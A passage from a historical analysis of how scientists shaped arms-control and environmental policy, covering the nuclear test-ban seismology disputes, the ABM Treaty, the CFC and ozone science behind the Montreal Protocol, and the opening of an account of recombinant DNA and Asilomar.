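The historian Kai-Henrik Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) describes how Soviet and American experts, meeting again in November 1959, drew conflicting conclusions from the same explosions about how seismic magnitude (M) depends on yield in kilotons (Y). The American formula was M = 3.65 + log Y, and the Soviet formula was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. At 20 kilotons they nearly agree, giving 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, this gap greatly affected estimates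 of how many earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000, and the Soviet scientists eventually estimated 3,000.

Much of the difference came from which readings each side used. The Soviet scientists left out readings from stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, in a "shadow zone" where the structure of the Earth's mantle weakens the waves. The Americans used every reading, which lowered the average. Each side accused the other of fitting the data to its politics.

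Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its delegates to stress disagreement. The data were weak enough that honest scientists could read them as their governments preferred.

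Neither formula matched later measurements. A 1981 formula for Nevada, which Richards and Zavales cite, gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton explosion, about halfway between the two. A 1992 formula for what became the main Soviet test site gives 4.45, so explosions there were easier to detect than either delegation had assumed. American estimates of how many earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions were also far too high. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at about zero.

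The other American argument was that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion. An ordinary underground explosion crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls, which flex and spring back, so the waves are much weaker. Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research institute RAND, calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. An explosion 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb might then escape detection.

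Teller had suggested the research, and Latter opposed a ban, so the Soviet delegates had some reason for suspicion. But Bethe, who supported a ban, presented the theory alongside Latter because he thought it was correct. In 1960 American experiments with chemical explosives confirmed the effect, though the factor was below 300. Digging the cavity also proved difficult. By 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million on an experiment that required a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, and had not begun to build the cavity.

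### How many inspections?

The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. The Western governments wanted the right to inspect any event that nobody had positively identified as an earthquake, which would have opened much of the Soviet Union's seismic activity to inspectors. The Soviet government would allow inspection only of events that showed positive signs of an explosion. The Western experts said that no such signs existed, so this rule would have allowed almost no inspections.

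An inspection team would have had to search 40 to 80 square miles for signs such as recently used tunnels, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material. Soviet officials saw this as an opportunity for spying. The table, drawn from Richards and Zavales and TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, shows how many inspections a year each side offered on Soviet territory.

| Date | Western proposal | Soviet proposal |
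|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the earlier 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

The Western number fell partly because better records cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. But new data also gave sceptics some support. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton explosion in a New Mexico salt formation, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it. Seismologists estimated its depth at 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres, and under the criteria Moscow had proposed it would have counted as an earthquake.

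In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conference in London tried to break the deadlock by proposing sealed, automatic recording stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". An international commission would collect the records and would then need to request very few inspections, according to the *Newsletter* of the Federation of American Scientists (1962). Within about two months the Soviet government had adopted the idea in the official talks. It offered three sites and agreed to let foreigners help install the equipment.

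This is the best-documented case of a Pugwash idea becoming a government's position. The idea did not lead to an agreement, because the Soviet negotiators wanted the boxes to replace inspections and the Americans did not. The Americans would have accepted as few as seven boxes, but the Soviets were still offering three when the talks ended on 31 January 1963.

### How the advisers' split led to a partial ban

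Until late 1957 Eisenhower heard mostly from scientists who wanted to keep testing, such as Teller and Ernest Lawrence of the Livermore weapons laboratory. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, he created a President's Science Advisory Committee, whose members, including Bethe, were much more open to a ban. In spring 1958 Eisenhower rejected advice to accept Khrushchev's offer of a moratorium, but by August he had proposed pausing tests and opening formal negotiations.

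Teller's side could not stop the talks, but it could make a complete ban harder to defend. Teller compared the problem to a contest between police and bootleggers, with the advantage to the bootleggers. He could always describe a smaller or better-hidden test, and his opponents could never promise to detect every one. The dispute was partly about how much undetected tests mattered. In 1962 a Pentagon panel estimated that the proposed system could detect explosions down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons in one common type of rock, and judged that smaller secret tests would still teach Soviet designers a great deal. Bethe's panel had accepted a similar limit in 1958 and called the risk small. Richards and Zavales argue that governments were asking technical experts to decide what was acceptable, which was a political question.

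A ban on testing everywhere except underground avoided the dispute. Eisenhower suggested a narrower version in April 1959, at the height of the arguments over Hardtack and the cavity. It covered only tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, and Khrushchev rejected it, objecting that the United States would go on testing underground and in space. In August 1962 the Western governments proposed a partial ban that also covered space, alongside a draft of a complete ban. By then Kennedy also had to consider the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. On the day the black-box talks ended, Teller told influential Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Khrushchev accepted the partial ban in July 1963, and the treaty provided for no inspections or control posts.

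Some scientists' doubts about detection therefore helped to limit the treaty, just as other scientists' fallout measurements helped to bring it about. These doubts were only one factor. Even with better seismology, the Soviet objection to inspectors might have prevented a complete ban, and some American opponents would not have changed their minds. According to TIME, Senator Henry Jackson said in 1962, "Scientific findings don't change fundamental principles."

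### Adler and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Experts may have had more influence on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. Arms-control theorists reasoned that if one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other could no longer deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. That country would then build more missiles and, in a crisis, might be tempted to strike first.

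Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with creating this understanding of arms control and spreading it abroad, including to the Soviet Union. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not check the theories against experience. Adler argues that their expectations came largely from the experts' models, and that military and economic pressures alone cannot explain why the superpowers chose this form of cooperation. The treaty's content gives him some support, because public fear of nuclear war might lead to demands for fewer bombs but hardly for weaker defences. The historian Cameron writes that the 1972 agreements fitted well with the aims of Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the leading theorists.

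But the treaty suited other people too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that scholars have attributed to arms control: disarmament, stability, and advantage over the other side. It argues that supporters of the ABM Treaty advanced all three at once, without agreeing on which mattered. If so, Adler's community may not have had the shared policy aim that Haas's definition requires, and the treaty's fit with one theory does not show that the theory produced it. The experts were not unanimous, since Brennan, who had explained American strategy to Soviet scientists in 1962, had become a prominent advocate of missile defence by 1969. Many Americans also protested against missile-defence sites in the late 1960s, which gave politicians a reason unrelated to strategic theory to limit them.

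The least certain step is the spread of the idea to Moscow. Talensky's remark about mobile missiles suggests that Soviet planners had read or heard about American theories. But several eminent Soviet participants did not understand Brennan's proposals even when he explained them in person, and Soviet strategists could have worked out the danger of missile defences themselves. Adler makes a good case that experts helped shape the treaty, but a weaker one that there would have been no treaty without them.

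### What private access gains and costs

Private advisers can give officials proposals specific enough to use, such as a number of stations or a design for a sealed recorder. They can also reach a government that does not answer to voters. The Soviet Union had no campaign like the Baby Tooth Survey, and a scientist there who wanted to change policy had to persuade somebody in power. Face-to-face talks can correct mistaken beliefs about an opponent's intentions, as they did for the Western delegates in Geneva.

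But private advisers can do little if officials refuse to listen. Privacy also makes it harder for them to defend their work. When Kissinger disputed Russell's public account of the black-box proposal, Rotblat asked the *New York Times* to let him set out the record "while keeping to the agreed procedure about public comments on these conferences", according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS* catalogue. Privacy makes success hard to verify too. Pugwash (1964) claimed in its newsletter that its discussions had inspired a Soviet proposal in 1962 to let each superpower keep a small nuclear force during disarmament. The American physicist Bernard Feld had noticed at the time that the proposal resembled Western ideas, but the resemblance does not show how the idea reached Moscow.

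The test-ban talks allow a comparison between the two routes. Governments banned the tests that caused fallout, which the public had campaigned against, and left underground tests to the experts. The comparison is rough, because tests in the atmosphere were also easier to detect. By the late 1960s, seismologists had solved most of the technical problem and could detect underground tests to the standard that the United States had demanded in 1963. But with fallout largely gone, few voters were still pressing for a complete ban, and governments did not agree on the text of one until 1996.

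## How atmospheric scientists built the case against CFCs

Hardly anyone worried about spray cans until 1974, when two chemists calculated what the gas inside them might do to the upper atmosphere. The gas was a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), one of a family of chlorine, fluorine and carbon compounds that General Motors chemists developed in the late 1920s as safe refrigerants. CFCs do not burn, are not poisonous and react with almost nothing. By the early 1970s manufacturers also used them to propel sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. The British scientist James Lovelock found traces of CFCs in the air far from any factory, and he and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that the compounds posed no conceivable hazard.

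### One chlorine atom, many ozone molecules

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where CFCs eventually went. In June 1974 they reported in *Nature* that they could find nothing in the lower atmosphere that removed them. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the short ultraviolet wavelengths that could break them apart do not reach the ground. The molecules drift up into the stratosphere, which contains most of the Earth's ozone (O<sub>3</sub>, a form of oxygen with three atoms). Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops.

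A gas released at a steady rate builds up until as much breaks down each year as factories emit. The amount in the air then equals annual emissions multiplied by the average lifetime of a molecule. Molina and Rowland put that lifetime at 40 to 150 years for the two main CFCs. At the time, the air held about five years' worth of production, so constant emissions would eventually multiply the amount by roughly 10 to 30. Emissions were also growing. American output of fluorocarbons had risen by 8.7 per cent a year from 1961 to 1971, a rate that doubles output about every eight years.

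Between 20 and 40 kilometres up, ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

Adding them together and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves:

O<sub>3</sub> + O → 2O<sub>2</sub>

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up a free oxygen atom, which could otherwise have joined an ordinary oxygen molecule to make new ozone, and releases the chlorine atom unchanged. The chlorine is therefore a catalyst and can repeat the cycle.

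A chlorine atom stops destroying ozone when it reacts with something else. Most often it takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not attack ozone. But this reaction is inherently about a thousand times slower than the one with ozone, and another molecule, hydroxyl (OH), can later break up the hydrogen chloride and release the chlorine. The cycle ends for good only when the chlorine drifts down to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. Estimates of how many ozone molecules one atom destroys before then depend on altitude and latitude. A teaching summary from Columbia University gives about 10,000, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used a figure of more than 100,000.

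Molina and Rowland had no measurements of ozone loss, but they showed that the quantities of chlorine were large enough to matter. At steady state, CFC production at the 1972 rate would release about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above each square centimetre of the Earth's surface. Other researchers had estimated that high-flying aircraft emitting nitric oxide molecules at the same rate would reduce total ozone by 6 per cent, and the chlorine cycle destroyed ozone more efficiently than the nitrogen cycle.

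Two other points in the paper became important later. The calculation covered only reactions between gases, because almost nothing was known about reactions on the surface of particles in the stratosphere. And because CFCs take years to rise to the stratosphere, any damage would keep growing for some time after emissions fell, and recovery might take as long as the gases last. If governments waited until they could measure a loss of ozone, a larger loss would by then be unavoidable.

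### The spray-can ban and the falling estimates

In September 1974, Rowland and Molina called for an end to CFC spray cans, and newspapers and television took up the story. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress that December that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, and it repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975. The promise left scientists to prove the harm and DuPont to judge whether they had done so. Producers paid for atmospheric research as well as public relations, and they could fairly point out that nobody had observed any loss of ozone.

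The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, supported the hypothesis in September 1976. It estimated that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer, with a possible range of 2 to 20 per cent. Federal agencies announced within weeks that they would restrict CFC sprays, and in March 1978 they banned nearly all of them. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use. Other propellants were cheap, and many customers had already switched to pumps and roll-on deodorants. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.

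Congress had meanwhile lowered the standard of proof. Its 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate a substance if it could "reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and endanger health, even without evidence that harm had occurred. In October 1980 the agency announced that it was considering limits on all remaining uses of CFCs, such as refrigeration and foam. It did not follow this up, and over the next few years the Academy's estimates of ozone loss fell sharply.

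| Academy report | Estimated eventual ozone loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 per cent | Chemists had found that chlorine could be locked up in another compound, chlorine nitrate |
| 1979 | 16.5 per cent | A new laboratory measurement implied more hydroxyl, which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent | Further measurements implied less hydroxyl |
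| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent | More revisions to the reaction rates |

Each figure is a forecast for emissions staying at roughly their level at the time. The forecasts changed because modellers added new laboratory results on individual reactions, and a new rate for one reaction could double or halve the forecast. All the later estimates were within the Academy's 1976 range, but officials and journalists mostly used the central figure, which fell by a factor of at least four between 1979 and 1984.

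The falling estimates made it harder to argue for new rules. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, formed in 1980 by the producers and their customers, could now argue that the danger was shrinking with each report and that waiting for better science carried little risk. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little interest in new environmental regulation, and its first EPA administrator called the ozone theory controversial. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes by then. The highest estimate, in 1979, had not led to new rules either, so the change of government and the cost of replacing refrigerants and solvents probably mattered at least as much as the estimates.

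International talks did little better. On 22 March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Each side in the talks had proposed the rule that would require the least change at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already banned CFCs in spray cans and wanted others to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its companies were far from reaching.

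### One assessment in place of many

Until then each government had relied largely on its own experts, and British reviews had been more sceptical than American ones. Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist at NASA, organised a joint review with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, the United Nations weather agency), the UN Environment Programme and several other bodies. About 150 scientists from 11 countries took part, and their three-volume 1985 assessment came out early in 1986.

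Atmospheric scientists' models projected an eventual ozone loss of about 5 to 9 per cent if emissions of the two main CFCs stayed at the 1980 rate, with larger losses near the poles. When the models included the buildup of other gases, such as methane and carbon dioxide, these offset much of the effect, so the total loss stayed small for decades if CFC emissions were steady. If CFC emissions grew by 3 per cent a year, however, the loss reached about 10 per cent within 70 years and then accelerated. Measurements showed that the amount of the two CFCs in the air had nearly doubled since 1975.

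The result shifted attention from the loss at current emissions to the growth of the industry. World production had fallen after the spray-can bans but was rising again by 1983 as other uses expanded. A company could dispute a forecast of 7 per cent, but unlimited growth was much harder to defend. In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would accept a reasonable international limit on the growth of production capacity. DuPont also endorsed limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

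### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna meeting, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay, Antarctica. The amount of ozone above the station each October had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. NASA's satellites had recorded similarly low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. When NASA scientists rechecked their data, they found that the depletion covered the whole continent.

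No model had predicted anything like the Antarctic ozone hole, so it embarrassed the modellers as well as the industry. Scientists proposed three competing explanations. The first was that winds were carrying ozone-poor air up from below. The second was that nitrogen compounds, produced by the Sun at the peak of its activity around 1980, were destroying the ozone. The third was that chlorine was reacting in Antarctica in a way that the models, which included only gas reactions, had missed.

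In 1986 Susan Solomon, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and her colleagues proposed how. In the dark polar winter, strong winds isolate the air over Antarctica, and it becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Chlorine that had been locked up in two harmless compounds reacts on the surface of the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO<sub>2</sub> → Cl<sub>2</sub> + HNO<sub>3</sub>

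When the Sun returns in spring, its light splits the Cl<sub>2</sub> into chlorine atoms, which attack ozone. Free oxygen atoms are too scarce at that height for the 1974 cycle to run quickly. But Molina and his wife, Luisa Molina, showed in the laboratory that two ClO molecules can combine, and that sunlight then breaks the pair apart and frees both chlorine atoms. This cycle turns two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules without free oxygen atoms.

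Scientists could test the rival theories inside the hole, where each predicted different conditions. In August and September 1987, a NASA-led expedition flew research aircraft from Punta Arenas, in southern Chile, including the ER-2, which could fly through the depleted layer. James Anderson, a Harvard chemist, had built an instrument for it that measured chlorine monoxide (ClO). If winds were responsible for the hole, ClO should have stayed low, but the instrument recorded concentrations hundreds of times higher than normal. On the early flights, ozone was still fairly plentiful where ClO was high. By the flight of 16 September, ozone dropped wherever ClO rose, almost point for point, as the plane crossed into the polar air. The scientists also found too little nitrogen oxide for the solar theory. They concluded that winds contributed by isolating the cold air in which chlorine destroyed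 the ozone.

### What Montreal decided before the proof arrived

On the same day, 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. They had to freeze consumption of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20 per cent below that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent below it from mid-1998. A freeze on halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, was to follow in 1992. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, which discouraged companies from moving production there. It also required governments to review the controls regularly, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments.

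NASA announced the expedition's main findings two weeks later. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, wrote in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* that negotiators had deliberately set the ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. They relied on the global models. At a UN meeting in Würzburg in April 1987, modellers from several countries had compared the proposed controls and found that a freeze on only the two main gases would not prevent ozone loss. This strengthened the case for covering other CFCs and halons.

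The 50 per cent figure, however, was a political compromise rather than a result from any model. The United States had wanted an eventual cut of about 95 per cent, while the European Community had at first offered little more than a freeze. The American position had barely survived at home. In the spring of 1987 several officials tried to weaken it, and newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative. But President Reagan's economic advisers concluded that preventing skin cancer would be worth far more than the controls would cost, and in June he approved a strong position.

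### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont

On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused three senators' request that the company keep its old promise. He told them that the scientific evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 14 March the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0.

The next day the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA had convened with other agencies, announced its results. The panel had reanalysed ground and satellite measurements, corrected for faulty instruments, and subtracted natural changes such as the solar cycle. It found that between 1969 and 1986, average ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the band of latitudes that includes most of the United States and Europe. Winter losses were larger and exceeded the models' predictions. The panel also concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic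 hole.

DuPont announced on 24 March that it would aim to stop making CFCs, but did not at first set a date. One of its scientists, Mack McFarland, had worked on the panel and briefed the company's executives. The panel's work also provided the first strong evidence of ozone loss over populated regions, which was roughly the observed damage DuPont had asked for in 1974. The governments in Montreal had acted on a forecast.

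The order of events shows what each decision could have rested on.

| Decision | Findings already available | Findings that came later |
|---|---|---|
| American ban on CFC sprays, March 1978 | The 1974 hypothesis; the Academy's 1976 estimate | Any measured loss of ozone |
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | The Academy's lowest estimate, 2 to 4 per cent | The Antarctic hole; the international assessment |
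| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | The international assessment; an unexplained hole | The aircraft results; the Trends Panel |
| DuPont's decision, March 1988 | The aircraft results; the Trends Panel | Assessments of how quickly users could switch |
| Phase-out of CFCs by 2000, agreed in London in June 1990 | The first reports of the treaty's expert panels | Measured losses in spring and summer |
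| Phase-out by 1996, agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 | The panels' second reports, including those losses | Evidence that the layer was recovering |

### Why did governments agree in 1987?

Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, applies his idea of an epistemic community to this case. He argues that a transnational group of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. The group persuaded some individuals and gained control of some decision-making channels. Haas considers its influence on the United States and DuPont most important, because their actions changed the choices facing every other government and company.

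Much of this fits. Watson organised the science at NASA, EPA officials wrote the risk assessments, and State Department diplomats took the case abroad. European governments, which relied more on advice from their chemical companies, moved later. However, the countries also had different commercial positions, so this comparison cannot isolate the experts' influence. Nor had the experts captured the US government, since officials such as Hodel disagreed with them and the final decision went to the president.

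In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Litfin doubts that the experts agreed on enough to settle the matter. She argues that the science of 1987 was compatible with several policies, and that knowledge brokers made one of them seem prudent. EPA staff, for example, began to emphasise the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere instead of the predicted loss of ozone. According to the models, modest limits might keep the average global loss small. But the world would have to cut emissions of the main CFCs by about 85 per cent just to stop the amount in the air from increasing. Both calculations were sound, but the second made a deep cut look like the cautious choice.

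Litfin also disputes the claim that the hole had no effect because negotiators left it out of their calculations. The dates support her. The forecasts in the 1985 assessment were within the range the Academy had already given, yet governments that had refused any limits in March 1985 accepted a 50 per cent cut thirty months later. In the meantime, the hole had shown that ozone could collapse suddenly, in a way no modeller had foreseen. Even before anyone knew the cause, this weakened the argument that it was safe to wait for better models. But CFC production was also growing again in this period, and a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, forced the EPA to set a timetable for deciding on new rules. Litfin's evidence shows that the hole probably helped and that framing mattered, but not how much each contributed.

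Edward Parson puts more weight on how the science was organised than on how it was framed. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), he argues that many findings had little effect until the international assessment gave governments a shared, authoritative account of them. Earlier national reviews had let each side cite its own experts. His argument explains well why sceptical governments and companies conceded in 1986 that some limit was reasonable, but it explains less about why the cut went far beyond what the industry had conceded.

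Some accounts explain that concession by commercial interest. American companies already lived under a spray-can ban and faced further rules at home, so an international treaty would at least bind their European competitors too. DuPont could expect to sell more expensive substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Many Europeans suspected at the time that the American position served DuPont. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the law professor Cass Sunstein, makes a related argument about national interest. It cites official estimates that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. The country would have gained more than $1.3 trillion even by acting alone.

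The timing of DuPont's decisions is hard to reconcile with the commercial argument. If the company had wanted a ban so that it could sell substitutes, it would hardly have cut back its research on them around 1980, resumed it only when regulation again seemed likely, and refused the senators' request in March 1988. The interest in a common international rule was real, but it arose from the threat of regulation, which came from the science. Sunstein's figures also depend on the science, because economists could put a value on the skin cancers avoided only after atmospheric scientists had estimated the loss of ozone and medical researchers had linked it to disease.

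By the test set out at the beginning, the scientists' influence on the 1987 agreement was decisive. The public could not see the harm and had not suspected it, and neither voters nor companies had any other reason to limit a safe and useful gas. Without the scientists, there would have been no treaty of this kind in the 1980s. They also needed allies, including a president who overruled part of his own cabinet; Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, who was a persistent negotiator; and an industry with a few large producers. These allies and the bargaining among governments determined the size of the 50 per cent cut.

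### From half to zero

Governments turned the cut into a ban over the next five years. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

The treaty's expert panels contributed to both decisions. One panel reviewed atmospheric science, another reviewed effects on health and the environment, and others (later merged) reviewed technology and economics. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, describe a strategy they call "start and strengthen", in which governments adopted modest controls first and tightened them as the panels reported. The panels sent their advice directly to member governments, without political editing. Canan and her co-authors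 helped build or study this system and praise it lavishly, but the record of the early 1990s largely supports them.

Parson's explanation is strongest for the technology panel, which recruited engineers from the companies that used CFCs and asked them how much each industry could cut and by when. Those engineers knew which uses were hard to replace, and they took part because further rules were likely and they wanted the rules to be accurate. They also learned from one another. Electronics firms had regarded the CFC they used to clean circuit boards as almost irreplaceable, but several found within a few years that they could use water-based cleaners or skip the cleaning. In 1989 the panel reached a conclusion that atmospheric scientists could not have supplied, that industrialised countries could cut the main CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000.

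Scientific findings were again *decisive* in the decision to ban CFCs outright, and the evidence for this is more direct than for 1987. The aircraft results identified the cause of the ozone hole, the Trends Panel found ozone loss over populated areas, and DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs within three weeks of refusing to. No new substitute, election or law explains such a quick change. The treaty allowed companies to keep selling half of the old amount, so it gave them no reason to stop altogether.

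Scientists were only one influence on the speed of the phase-out. By 1992 the producers had invested in substitutes and stood to gain if the old gases disappeared. European governments faced pressure from Green parties and consumers, and the panels kept finding that switching was easier than expected. Any of these might have brought the date forward.

Methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers use to kill soil pests, shows the importance of costs more clearly. It also destroys ozone, and the same panels reviewed it under the same treaty. Canan and colleagues introduce research by their co-author Brian Gareau on how agricultural interests delayed its phase-out with the support of the American, Canadian and Australian governments. Expert panels had far less success when the users were politically strong and disputed that the alternatives worked.

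### The state of the recovery

In the latest complete assessment, from 2022, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica if governments keep current policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports these dates and adds that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists an executive summary of the next assessment, with the full report to follow at the end of 2026.

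The size of the hole in a single year is a poor measure of this trend, because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, kept a larger area cold, and the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season (NOAA, 2026). Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) compared observed changes with the pattern that models predict from falling emissions, and concluded that natural variation was very unlikely to explain the recovery.

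One of the treaty's exemptions is now slowing the recovery. Governments did not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because they assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) re-examines that exemption. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that new research suggests rising emissions of these substances, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

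## When scientists restrict their own work: recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Molecular biologists in the early 1970s warned about their own experiments before anyone outside their field had noticed a danger, whereas scientists in the disputes over fallout and ozone warned about harm that other people were causing. The biologists paused some of the work and wrote safety rules for the rest, and the American government adopted the rules. When city councils and Congress then tried to turn the rules into law, many biologists resisted.

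### Cutting and joining DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Researchers cut the pieces with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria use to chop up foreign DNA. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an especially useful one, EcoRI. It cuts the two strands of the double helix at slightly different points, which leaves a short single-stranded tail on each piece. Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis of Stanford University showed that these tails are "sticky", meaning that each can pair with the tail on any other DNA that EcoRI has cut, whether from a toad or a bacterium. Another enzyme then seals the join.

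To copy the new molecule, researchers usually insert the foreign piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries alongside its main chromosome. They put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common gut bacterium, which copies it each time the cell divides. In good conditions *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, so after ten hours one cell can have 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, descendants. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, also of Stanford, used the method in 1973 to join two plasmids that each made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic.

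The alarm had begun two years earlier, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981, so he was describing rules he had issued. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and one version of the plan would have put the hybrid into *E. coli*. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object to putting tumour-virus genes into a bacterium that lives in people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the experiment.

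Several things would have to go wrong for such an experiment to hurt anyone. A bacterium carrying the gene would have to leave the laboratory, perhaps inside a researcher, since many still sucked cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to stop the liquid. It would have to survive outside or pass its plasmid to a hardier bacterium. The gene would then have to work in its new surroundings and produce something harmful. The chance of an accident is roughly the chances of these steps multiplied together, so a precaution that makes any one step a thousand times less likely makes the accident a thousand times less likely. In the early 1970s nobody knew how likely any of the steps was.

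Some early polio vaccine had contained SV40, and in January 1973 about 100 scientists reviewed what was known about the several million people who had received it. They found no sign of a change in cancer rates. This was reassuring, but the data were incomplete and did not show what the virus's genes might do inside a gut bacterium.

### The 1974 letter

In June 1973 Boyer described his work with Cohen at a conference on nucleic acids. Two younger researchers asked the organisers to discuss the hazards, and the next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards and agreed to publish the request. The Academy gave the task to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. One member, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

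In a letter published in July 1974, the group asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new plasmids that carried genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that the strain did not already have. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The group also asked researchers to weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria, asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

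The group could not enforce the pause, but researchers appear to have kept to it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped his own experiments and sent a 16-page memorandum to hundreds of colleagues arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease in Britain, complained that the authors had been pompous.

### Who came to Asilomar

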